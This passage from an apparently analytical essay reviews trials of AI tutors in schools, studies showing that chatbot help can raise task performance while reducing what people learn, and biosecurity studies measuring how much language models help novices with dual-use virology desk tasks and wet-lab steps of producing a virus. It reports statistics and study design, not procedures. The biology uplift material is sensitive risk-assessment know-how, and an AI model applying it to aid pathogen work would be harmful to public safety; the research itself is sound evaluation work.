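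A chatbot has only what the learner reports, which may omit the crucial detail, as with the laser's capacitor. The surgery trials are therefore good evidence for automated coaching where instruments can measure the work, but weak evidence for typed advice about work done by hand. Of the 23 students who used the program, 22 said they would prefer to learn from both the program and a teacher.

### Compared with written material and the internet

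The written hints in the Eedi trial are close to a content-matched text, because each one addressed the misconception behind the option the student had chosen. Students who chatted with LearnLM were ten percentage points more likely than those who got hints to answer the first question on the next topic correctly (roughly 0.26 standard deviations). This is better evidence of learning than success on a second try at the same question, because a tutor can lead a student to a particular answer. However, the hints only prompted students to reflect, so students who chatted probably got more explanation and spent more time on the mistake.

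*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) comes closest to testing the claim that AI adds nothing by explaining public information. In spring 2025, the researchers gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. The topic was blockchain technology, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR. Everyone got an introductory reading of about 1,300 words and could use the web, including Wikipedia and the college library's site. The researchers also let a randomly chosen group use AI and gave them a ChatGPT account with GPT-4o.

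Nobody could use AI or the internet on the tests. The students who had been allowed AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a five-question test straight afterwards (*p* = 0.021) and 0.21 higher on an unannounced ten-question test a week later (*p* = 0.068). They also wrote better essays that day without help, by 0.24 standard deviations.

Cheating may have inflated the first result. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules on the first test, and when Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted to this, the effect fell to 0.15. Excluding those the supervisors caught reduced it only to 0.24. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so the later results are more trustworthy, though less precise.

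This is direct but modest evidence against premise 2. The control students had the public internet and an introduction written for beginners, yet they seem to have learned less in the same time. An effect of 0.21 to 0.28 would move an average student to about the 60th percentile. The effect might be larger for people facing material above their level, like the novices in VanLehn and colleagues' physics experiments. The Middlebury students were strong readers with an average SAT score of 1386, so the introduction was probably not too hard for them.

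The gain also came mostly from students in the middle of the range. More students with AI reached 60%, but the best and worst scores hardly changed. On this evidence, AI raised the average without producing many more exceptional performers, although a five-question test is a crude way to identify them.

The following table lists the main trials by what the control group had. The effects on the Eedi questions are conversions from percentages.

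| Control group had | Trial | Participants | AI tutor | Test | Effect (*d*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active-learning class | Kestin and colleagues, in Oreopoulos and Low | Harvard physics students | PS2 Pal | After one lesson | Gain about doubled |
| Lessons without Gemini | *Teaching with Gemini* | 1,763 students, Sierra Leone | Gemini Guided Learning, led by teachers | Math, after eight weeks | 0.26 |
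| Remedial sessions, mostly with practice software | Oreopoulos and Low | Students behind in math, 18 US schools | Khanmigo, launched with GPT-4 | Standardized math test | 0.06 to 0.08 a year |
| Same chatbot, problems in fixed order | Chung and colleagues | 770 students, Taipei | Personalized practice, GPT-4o problems | Written Python exam | 0.15 |
| Human tutor | *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | 74 students, UK | LearnLM (Gemini 2.0 Flash), human review | First question on next topic | 0.15, uncertain |
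| Human expert | *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* | 47 medical students | Virtual Operative Assistant | Simulated surgery | AI group ahead |
| Written hint | *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | 165 students, UK | LearnLM (Gemini 2.0 Flash), human review | First question on next topic | 0.26 |
| Introductory reading and the web | Contractor and Reyes | 211 US undergraduates | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Same day; a week later | 0.28; 0.21 |

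### How much of the gain comes from explanation

To isolate the effect of personalized explanation, researchers would have to give both groups the same content, practice and time, and explain the material individually to only one of them. None of these trials does this fully. At Harvard, both groups covered the same content, but students with the tutor worked individually and, as Contractor and Reyes point out, could choose how long to spend. In Tennessee, the grades that used Khanmigo also got a new system of exercises matched to each student's level.

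At Middlebury, both groups spent the same amount of time, but students with AI spent a smaller share of it on writing and a larger share on reading and searching. ChatGPT explained concepts for 56% of the students who had access and drafted text for 29%. Some students may have learned more because it explained things well, and others because it saved them time on the essay.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments with AI and found an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations. This shows that AI tends to help students learn, but the average combines very different systems and control groups, so it can't show why AI helps.

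Asher and colleagues' experiment with the fence problem isolated explanation better than any of these trials, and in that experiment only conversation with the model helped. The effect was 0.24 standard deviations, close to LearnLM's advantage over written hints and to the effects at Middlebury. These three experiments were small and used different tests, so their results could agree by chance. Still, about a quarter of a standard deviation is a reasonable estimate of how much a 2025 language model helped people who already had suitable written material.

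### Students who barely use the tutor

School trials measure the effect of offering students a tutor, and many students hardly use it. Oreopoulos and Low matched Khanmigo's message records to the exercises of 563 students in the second year. Nearly all of them (96%) had tried Khanmigo at some point. But the median student wrote to it on just one practice day in three, and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they got something wrong.

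Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. About 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, 13% were minimal replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer, and 9% were off-topic, including requests for jokes. Some of Khanmigo's questions may have called for only a bare answer.

In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window for Khanmigo, its AI tutor, open automatically, but the researchers found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. Khan Academy's leadership has called Khanmigo "a non-event" for most students, who often struggled to come up with questions.

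Younger children used an AI tutor even less. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which elementary school students in two districts had scheduled time for an AI reading program, and some were randomly assigned a human helper as well. Among the children without a helper, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used the program. Including those who never logged on, they averaged about two and five minutes a week in the two districts, though the provider recommended 30. The children who used it tended to be the stronger students.

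The helpers, who were after-school staff in one district and middle school students in the other, encouraged the children but didn't teach them to read. They raised average use by one minute a week in one district and about four in the other, and reading scores did not improve. The trials show that some schools have trouble getting children to open the program, but not whether the AI itself works, since every child had access to it.

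An effective tutor can have a small average effect if students rarely use it. Suppose talking to Khanmigo after every mistake would raise a student's scores by 0.3 standard deviations over a year, about as much as good human tutoring. If students do this after 17% of their mistakes, and the benefit is proportional, they gain 0.3 × 0.17, or about 0.05 standard deviations. The Tennessee trial's estimates were too imprecise to distinguish that from zero. The small effect in Tennessee is therefore compatible with Khanmigo being either an excellent tutor that students rarely used or no use at all.

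There is some evidence that Khanmigo added little even when students used it. Among students who had it, those who mastered more skills improved more, but once the researchers accounted for the number of skills mastered, those who chatted with it more did not. This is only a correlation, and students may chat more when they are struggling.

Students used the AI much more when they had a reason to. In Sierra Leone, where teachers built it into lessons, 69% of students met the target for use, according to Ghahramani. At Middlebury, about 70% of students who were allowed to use AI did so. They had an essay to finish and could win money for doing well, and ChatGPT would write for them if they asked. Contractor and Reyes estimate that the immediate effect was 0.28 standard deviations for all students who were allowed to use AI, and 0.41 for those who used it because they were allowed to.

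Khanmigo withheld answers, which probably made it less attractive to students who mainly wanted to finish an exercise. Khan Academy had a good reason for this design, since students with unrestricted GPT-4 did worse on later exams in a trial by Bastani and colleagues.

### The age of the models

All of these trials used models that are old by late-2026 standards. The Harvard Gazette reported the physics results in September 2024, so PS2 Pal's model was no newer than that. The Middlebury students used GPT-4o in spring 2025, and the Taipei course, which used GPT-4o for its problems, ended that June. Eedi's students used a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash in May and June 2025, and Google was already advising other researchers to use Gemini 2.5 Pro by the time the results came out. The Khanmigo trial ran until spring 2026, but Khan Academy had launched the tutor with GPT-4 three years earlier. Google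 did not identify the version of Gemini in its announcement of the Sierra Leone results.

Newer models are far more capable, but it isn't clear how much more students would learn from them. In school math, accuracy was hardly a problem even in 2025, when LearnLM made five errors in 3,617 messages. Tutors most often stepped in because the model kept asking questions for too long, and a better model might judge more skillfully when to stop. Greater knowledge wouldn't help students who never open the chat, but a model that could speak or look at their work might get more of them to use it.

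Newer models could make a bigger difference with difficult material. Everyone in these trials except the surgery students was learning school subjects or introductory college material, for which good explanations are easy to find. A more capable model may be able to explain specialist work that older models got wrong and that nobody has rewritten for beginners, but none of these trials tested that.

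New trials are unlikely to catch up with the latest models soon. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes a trial of Eedi's tutor with about 5,900 UK students during the 2026–27 school year. Even if the researchers start with the newest model, it will probably be out of date by the time they publish.

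## Doing a task with AI help and learning to do it

In most trials of AI tutors, students take the final test without the tutor, so their scores measure retained skill, which is how well someone does a task once the help is gone. Assisted performance is how well someone does it with the help. Schools care most about retained skill, but someone using a language model for their own project can keep it open until the project is finished, so assisted performance usually matters more to them.

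A chatbot can improve someone's work on a task while reducing what they learn from it. Fan (2026) explains in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that psychologists have long distinguished between performance during practice and learning that lasts. People often remember more when practice is harder, because they have to recall things and correct their own mistakes. They may learn less when a chatbot does this for them.

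### A chatbot in Turkish math classes

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In the fall of 2023, about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took a closed-book exam in which every problem closely resembled one they had practiced. Both the practice and the exam counted toward their grades.

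The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice:

- The control group had the textbook and their course notes.
- The "GPT Base" group also had a chat window much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4, which usually gave the answer to anyone who asked.
- The "GPT Tutor" group had the same model with different instructions. Teachers had supplied the solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, and the model was to give hints without the full solution.

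An earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, contains the detailed estimates:

| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base students scored 48% higher than the control group in practice and 17% lower on the exam. The 17% is relative to the control group's score and amounts to about five points out of a hundred, or 0.2 standard deviations.

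GPT Tutor avoided this loss but produced no gain. Its students scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice, but no higher on an exam with nearly the same problems an hour later. They believed that the tutor had improved their exam results, and GPT Base students did not notice that they had learned less.

GPT Base students seem to have learned less because they copied its answers. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" Its mistakes in simple arithmetic also hurt their practice scores about as much as its mistakes in reasoning, though students could have caught the arithmetic mistakes by checking. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT Base for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. If its mistakes had misled students, its faulty reasoning on a practice problem should have lowered their scores on the matching exam problem,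 but the researchers found no evidence of this.

### How people use the help

Later experiments also suggest that most of the harm comes from asking AI for answers. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave fraction problems to American adults, some of whom had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning and set three more.

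In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for the control group. This gap is probably inflated, because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that check by asking it for answers. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, or 0.2 standard deviations, about the same as in Turkey.

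Most people with AI in the second experiment (61%) said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost as many as the control group. The groups scored similarly on a short test at the start, but participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between the groups could explain the result.

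The Middlebury experiment, in which students with ChatGPT did better on later tests taken without it, fits this pattern too. Contractor and Reyes read the students' conversations and found that 61% of AI users had only worked with ChatGPT, mostly by asking it to explain things. These students scored 0.34 standard deviations above the control group on the same day's test and 0.24 above it a week later. Another 9% had ChatGPT do the work for them. Their first essays were 1.50 standard deviations better than the control group's, but the essays they wrote alone a week later were slightly worse. This group had only about seven students, so the exact differences are unreliable.

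Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different ways of using the same AI. Contractor and Reyes found six of these. In four, the researchers steered some people toward doing their own thinking, for example by requiring notes or withholding answers, and those people scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. In the other two, steering made no clear difference.

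Many students outside experiments seem to use AI in the less helpful way. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied ten years of records from ALEKS, an online math platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems.

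On supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. On unsupervised tests, they rose by 85%. For a student who used to have a 50% chance of being right, that chance would fall to 43% with supervision and rise to 65% without it. The records don't show who used AI, and the estimate of the supervised fall is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2% to 44%. But it is hard to think of a reason other than AI use why students would get worse at a type of problem on supervised tests and better at it on unsupervised ones.

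### Reading a summary or searching for oneself

A chatbot can also replace the work of finding and comparing sources. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People learned about a topic, such as growing vegetables, from either a language model or ordinary web search, then wrote advice for a friend. Those who had used the language model felt they had learned less. According to a summary on the library news site infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 evaluators who didn't know where the advice came from rated the language model users' advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy.

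The two groups might have seen different information, so in some experiments Melumad and Yun gave both the same facts. In another, everyone used Google, but some participants saw the usual links and others saw an AI summary. The people who read summaries still had shallower knowledge. In an announcement by New Mexico State University (NMSU), Yun says that searchers have to compare and combine sources, whereas language models "collapse that effort into a single summary".

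If Yun is right, integrating information is good practice, and a person who gets a ready-made summary misses that practice. The summary may still be useful, for example to a gardener who wants to know when to plant tomatoes.

The experiments are weaker evidence about skill than about how people write advice. Melumad and Yun judged depth from participants' own reports, evaluators' ratings and analysis of the text, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. They suggest that language models may be less useful than search for learning how to do things, but they did not test participants by having them grow vegetables. PsyPost reports that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice.

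The Middlebury students took real tests and spent the same amount of time on the task whether or not they used AI, and those with AI learned more. Shallow knowledge may therefore come less from the summary than from people stopping after reading it.

### Learning to program with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects people learning a new skill for their work. They asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to write two pieces of code with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Some had an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

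The engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others (*d* = 0.74). The largest difference was on debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthropic, which published an account of the trial, suggests that the engineers without AI got better at debugging because they made more mistakes and had to fix them.

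Again, the results varied with how people used the help. The seven engineers who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% on the quiz and took 22 minutes. The four who had the AI write everything averaged 39% and took 19.5 minutes. The groups were tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less when AI writes their code but thinks it may still save them time. About half of the AI group spent much of their time retyping the AI's code by hand, and the rest were 25% faster than the engineers without AI. The assistant also used GPT-4o, which was already an old model. Goedecke adds that faster workers complete more tasks, so someone who learns 75% as much from each task but completes twice as many would learn 1.5 times as much overall. He doesn't know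 whether this happens in practice.

A later experiment found a much larger benefit from AI while students could use it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), Bergh, Vassar and their colleagues gave computer science students three short tasks in the programming language C. One group could use ChatGPT and the other could search the web without AI. Among the 55 students in the analysis, the ChatGPT group scored 89% on the coding tasks and the web search group scored 69%.

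The order reversed on questions about the tasks. Immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the web group 53%, and two days later they scored 39% and 52%. Since both groups forgot very little, the ChatGPT group must have taken in less to begin with. However, some of the questions were about details of the code the students had submitted, and the ChatGPT group considered only 45% of that code their own, compared with 81% for the web group. Failing to recall details of code that someone else wrote doesn't show that a student can't write the next program.

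Other results are less discouraging. Bergh and Vassar cite an earlier experiment in which AI helped beginners write better Python code and had no significant effect on what they retained, immediately or a week later. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website. Signs of reliance on AI were associated with smaller gains in skill among people who seemed to use it instead of practicing, but not among those who seemed to use it alongside practice.

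### People who keep the help

The following table shows how the AI groups did relative to the control groups, first with the AI and then without it.

| Trial | Control group had | While AI was available | After the AI was gone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Textbook and notes | 14 points higher | 5 points lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Textbook and notes | 36 points higher | No difference |
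| Bergh and Vassar | Web search | 20 points higher | 12 to 13 points lower |
| Shen and Tamkin | No AI | No significant time saved | 17 points lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | Introductory reading and the web | Essays 0.34 *d* better | Tests 0.21 to 0.28 *d* better |

The definition of uplift doesn't require people to have learned anything, and a person who keeps the model gets the result in the second-to-last column. Anyone who reads only the last column would miss this and conclude that AI sometimes adds nothing or does harm.

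This matters for premise 2, that integrating public information adds no ability. Bergh and Vassar's control students had the public web, and their code was much worse than the code of students with AI. Bastani and colleagues' control students had their course textbook and solved fewer problems than students with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. In both trials, students could do more while they had the AI, even though they learned less. Poor exam results therefore don't support premise 2. Someone who rejects the premise also doesn't need to show that AI improves exam results, although the Middlebury results suggest that it can.

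A skeptic could reply that the chatbots in these trials did the work instead of explaining it. GPT Base gave students answers to copy, and ChatGPT wrote much of the code. Hiring a programmer would also have raised the students' scores, but that would not be an effect of good explanation.

This objection makes little practical difference for a desk task, because the finished product is text and a model that can explain it can often write it. The objection is much stronger for work done by hand, where the user has to turn the model's words into actions. A trial in which people could paste in the answer is therefore weak evidence of how well they would do such work.

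The GPT Tutor results are more relevant to such work because the students had to produce the answers themselves, using hints. Their practice scores rose more than those of students who could ask for answers. But the teachers had given GPT Tutor the correct solution to every problem, which someone attempting an unfamiliar project could not do.

Help that stays available may also keep people working. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people with AI skipped fewer problems than the control group while they had it. They skipped more after the researchers took it away, though this difference was not significant in the second experiment. The first result is the relevant one for someone who never loses access.

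Some experienced workers say that AI extends what they can do. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI had made possible for them, and 36.9% described work that had been beyond their reach. These are self-reports from people who already knew a great deal about programming. Choudhuri also concludes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, which leaves the judging to the developer.

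### When the user has to catch the mistake

Retaining a skill still matters for people who continue to have AI help, because they may need the skill to notice that something has gone wrong. Suppose a beginner asks a chatbot for a program that averages a class's test scores. If the program crashes, the beginner can paste in the error message and will probably get a fix without having to understand it.

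But suppose the program runs and reports an average of 58, when the true average is 68. Three of the 20 students were absent, and the program counted their blank scores as zeros. A beginner who understands the program may notice that 58 looks too low and check how it handles blanks, while one who doesn't will probably accept the number. If the chatbot has not seen the file, it can't warn the user about blanks they haven't mentioned.

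A simple calculation shows how much this skill could matter. Suppose a project has *n* steps, the model's advice on each is right with probability *r*, and the user catches and fixes a mistake with probability *s*. If the steps are independent and any uncorrected mistake ruins the project, then:

chance of success = [*r* + (1 − *r*) × *s*]^*n*

For a project with 20 steps, the chances are:

| Model's advice is right | User catches no mistakes | User catches half | User catches 90% |
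| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% of the time | 36% | 60% | 90% |
| 99% of the time | 82% | 90% | 98% |

A user who catches half the mistakes is much more likely to succeed than one who catches none with the less reliable model, but only eight percentage points more likely with the better one. Catching mistakes becomes important again in longer projects, because even with 99% reliable advice, a user who catches none has only a 37% chance of succeeding over 100 steps. These figures exaggerate the danger of any single mistake, since many mistakes in real projects are harmless or easy to undo.

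Models have become more reliable at school mathematics since 2023, when GPT Base gave wrong answers about half the time, and LearnLM made very few errors in the Eedi trial. But even a more knowledgeable model can't see a file or laboratory bench that the user has described badly, and a novice misled in this way may not know enough to notice.

The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's trial had an assistant that could see their code, but a lack of understanding may still have held some of them back. Four of them repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code without trying to understand the problem. They scored 24% on the quiz, the lowest of any group, and took 31 minutes, longer than the average for engineers without AI. They may have been weaker programmers from the start, who needed more fixes and would have been slow with any help.

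## Biology novices with a language model or with the internet

Researchers have also tested premise 2, the claim that integrating public information adds no ability, in biology. In these trials, one group can use a language model and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. The control group can therefore look up anything a search engine can find, unlike most control groups in education research.

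In the two largest trials with novices, which both used mid-2025 models, AI helped more with desk tasks than with wet-lab tasks. Novices with AI were right more than three times as often on desk tasks as novices with only the internet. They were no more likely to complete the main set of wet-lab tasks, though they may have done slightly better on some of the individual tasks.

If the group with AI does better, the repackaging claim's conclusion is false for that task, but these trials can't show whether premise 1 or premise 2 is false.

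### The studies of 2024

Two of the best-known early studies, one by the research organization RAND and one by OpenAI, had experts score participants' work on desk tasks about planning biological attacks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were, and that OpenAI found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, which was also not significant.

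OpenAI tested 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the difference between them may well be due to chance. The experts' larger gain is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that a model helps mainly by making specialist material easier to understand, which should have helped the students more.

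The two studies also differed in how freely the models answered. OpenAI gave its participants a research version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. RAND's participants used ordinary public models, which sometimes refused to answer, so RAND's result partly reflects those models' safeguards.

Critics also complain that the RAND study barred both groups from using printed materials. This probably hurt the control group more, since a model can replace a missing textbook. If so, the rule made uplift easier to find, so it can't explain why RAND found none.

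### Desk tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a much larger set of desk tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. "In silico" means on a computer. The researchers came mainly from the company Scale AI and SecureBio, the nonprofit whose staff member defended the tutoring argument in 2023. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments and gave them problems from eight task sets.

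Ten participants, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, and most did a single long programming task. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half per question to 13 hours for the longest task.

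Participants with AI could consult several models and compare their answers. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants without AI could search the web but had to avoid Google's AI summaries.

Overall, accuracy was over 17% with AI and about 5% without it. The group with AI did better on seven of the eight task sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks people to troubleshoot laboratory problems, the average score was 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without. On a similar test about human pathogens, it was 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without. Scores without AI were low partly because participants had to pick out every correct statement from a list, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong.

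Zhang and colleagues also had scores from experts who used the internet but no AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, including both of these. On a test of molecular biology, the experts scored higher, 32.5% to 25.3%. The comparison favors the novices because they had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions, while the experts had 15 to 30.

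### What "4.16 times" means

Novices with AI were about three and a half times as accurate as novices without it (a little over 17% versus about 5%). The paper's summary describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, as the label on its confidence interval in the results section shows.

The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The calculation goes like this:

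1. Without AI, a novice is right 5% of the time, so the odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053.
2. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.219.
3. Odds of 0.219 correspond to a chance of 0.219 ÷ 1.219, or about 18%.

The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. If it were a ratio of accuracies, the novices with AI would have been right 21% of the time. The odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies differ little here because the starting accuracy is low. With a starting accuracy of 50%, the same odds ratio would raise accuracy to 81%, only 1.6 times as high.

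The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87. If accuracy is 5% without AI, that means 12% to 27% with it. If ability follows a bell curve, a rise from 5% to 18% is an effect of roughly 0.7 standard deviations, well above the quarter of a standard deviation in the trials where people already had suitable written material.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The same ten people answered the questions in six of the eight task sets, so the results depend heavily on how those ten searched the web. Most of them were paid by the hour, with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to persist with confusing research papers. More determined people might have found more. Still, a gap this large is hard to attribute to motivation alone.

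### How the models helped at a desk

The notes that participants wrote after each task suggest that the control group, which had no AI, often could find only material written for people who knew more. One participant wrote that the resources were "far too complex for me to understand" and that a model could have simplified the terms. Another watched a whole video course to learn how a standard piece of software worked.

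It is less clear whether explanation produced the higher scores. Participants most often named explanations of concepts as the most useful kind of help (35%), followed by finding information (25%). But about 80% also asked a model directly for answers to key questions. One participant with AI described the work as finding answers more than learning the underlying principles. These scores measure performance with AI help, and the participants may have retained very little.

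Zhang and colleagues suggest that the improvement may come more from correcting errors than from explanation. In their analysis of participants' notes, access to AI raised the share that mentioned correcting a major error by 37 percentage points, but had no detectable effect on how often people explained things in their own words. This would fit the research on human tutors, where the evidence for feedback is stronger than the evidence for explanation. However, the notes were classified by a language model, which wrongly labelled 22% of the participants working without AI as having been refused by one, so its other labels may also be unreliable.

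AI helped on every task set except the longest, the 13-hour Long-Form Virology. Participants without AI averaged 58.2% on it and those with AI averaged 53.4%, a difference that was not significant. The researchers had given everyone the paper that contained the key information for this task. They think this removed much of the help AI could have given, because participants could read that one paper instead of searching the literature.

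If they are right, much of the benefit on the other tasks came from finding the right information, which is the selecting part of integration. The physics experiments instead suggest that a tutor should help novices follow a research paper, since it is too advanced for most of them. But only about 15 people did the virology task, all with technical backgrounds, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

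### Models that did better alone

On most of the tests, a model working alone scored higher than novices who had models to help them. On the molecular biology test, for example, a model alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%.

Many of these novices would therefore have done better by copying a good model's answer. Most tried to check the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Someone who knows no biology has little basis for choosing between two confidently worded answers and may reject the right one. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

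The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone 21.1%. The researchers see this as a sign that people add something on open-ended questions. But the exception may not be real, because a few participants found the questions posted in full online. The researchers stopped that part of the trial early as a result.

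A model's score when tested alone therefore poorly predicts what a novice can do with it. This matters because testing a model alone is much cheaper than running a trial with people.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of wet-lab tasks, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to work with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

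Participants got a goal for each of five tasks but no instructions, and nobody in the laboratory could tell them what to do. They had to work out a method and choose materials themselves, and they could try as often as they liked. Three of the tasks, which the researchers call the core sequence, represented the main steps of producing a virus, with harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. The staff who scored the results did not know which group a sample came from.

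The AI group could use the latest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so refusals were less of a problem than in the RAND study. Before the trial, everyone had four hours of training in using language models.

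| Task | Succeeded with internet only (76 people) | Succeeded with AI (77 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Completing all three core tasks was the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance. Four people with AI and five without it managed this. With numbers this small, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out, "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". (Active Site is the organization that ran the trial.)

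Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimate that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes moderate harm, no effect and a more than twofold benefit. They estimate a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all.

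The best evidence of a benefit comes from cell culture, which involves keeping cells alive and growing. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that fell just short of significance even in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (*p* = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and its successful participants typically needed three attempts instead of four.

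On a bell curve, the difference in cell culture across everyone in the trial is about 0.36 standard deviations, close to the average effect of human tutoring. But cell culture was one of five tasks, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several, which makes a chance result more likely.

AI may also have helped people get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final one of molecular cloning. Someone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so the 21 leads are not independent and are less impressive than they sound. Even so, getting further matters to a person who would have more than eight weeks.

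### A ten-person pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier and much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Ten employees who had never done wet-lab work tried a common three-day procedure with harmless materials. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet.

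On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the procedure, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would give the AI group a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the researchers report that four of the five with AI and three of the five without it had succeeded. The total of three conflicts with their own account, in which one person in the control group succeeded on the first attempt and one more on the second, which makes two.

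Experts also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, so the study is a poor measure of what novices can do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues present it mainly as practice for designing better trials. They recommend choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because an easy task leaves little room to detect uplift. Hong and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their core sequence was so hard that almost nobody in either group completed it.

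The pilot's most useful findings are about how people used the models. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could talk and see video often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers saw no such mistakes with o1, which answered in text, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

### Why novices gained less at the bench

Low statistical power explains part of the difference between the desk-based and laboratory results. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3.

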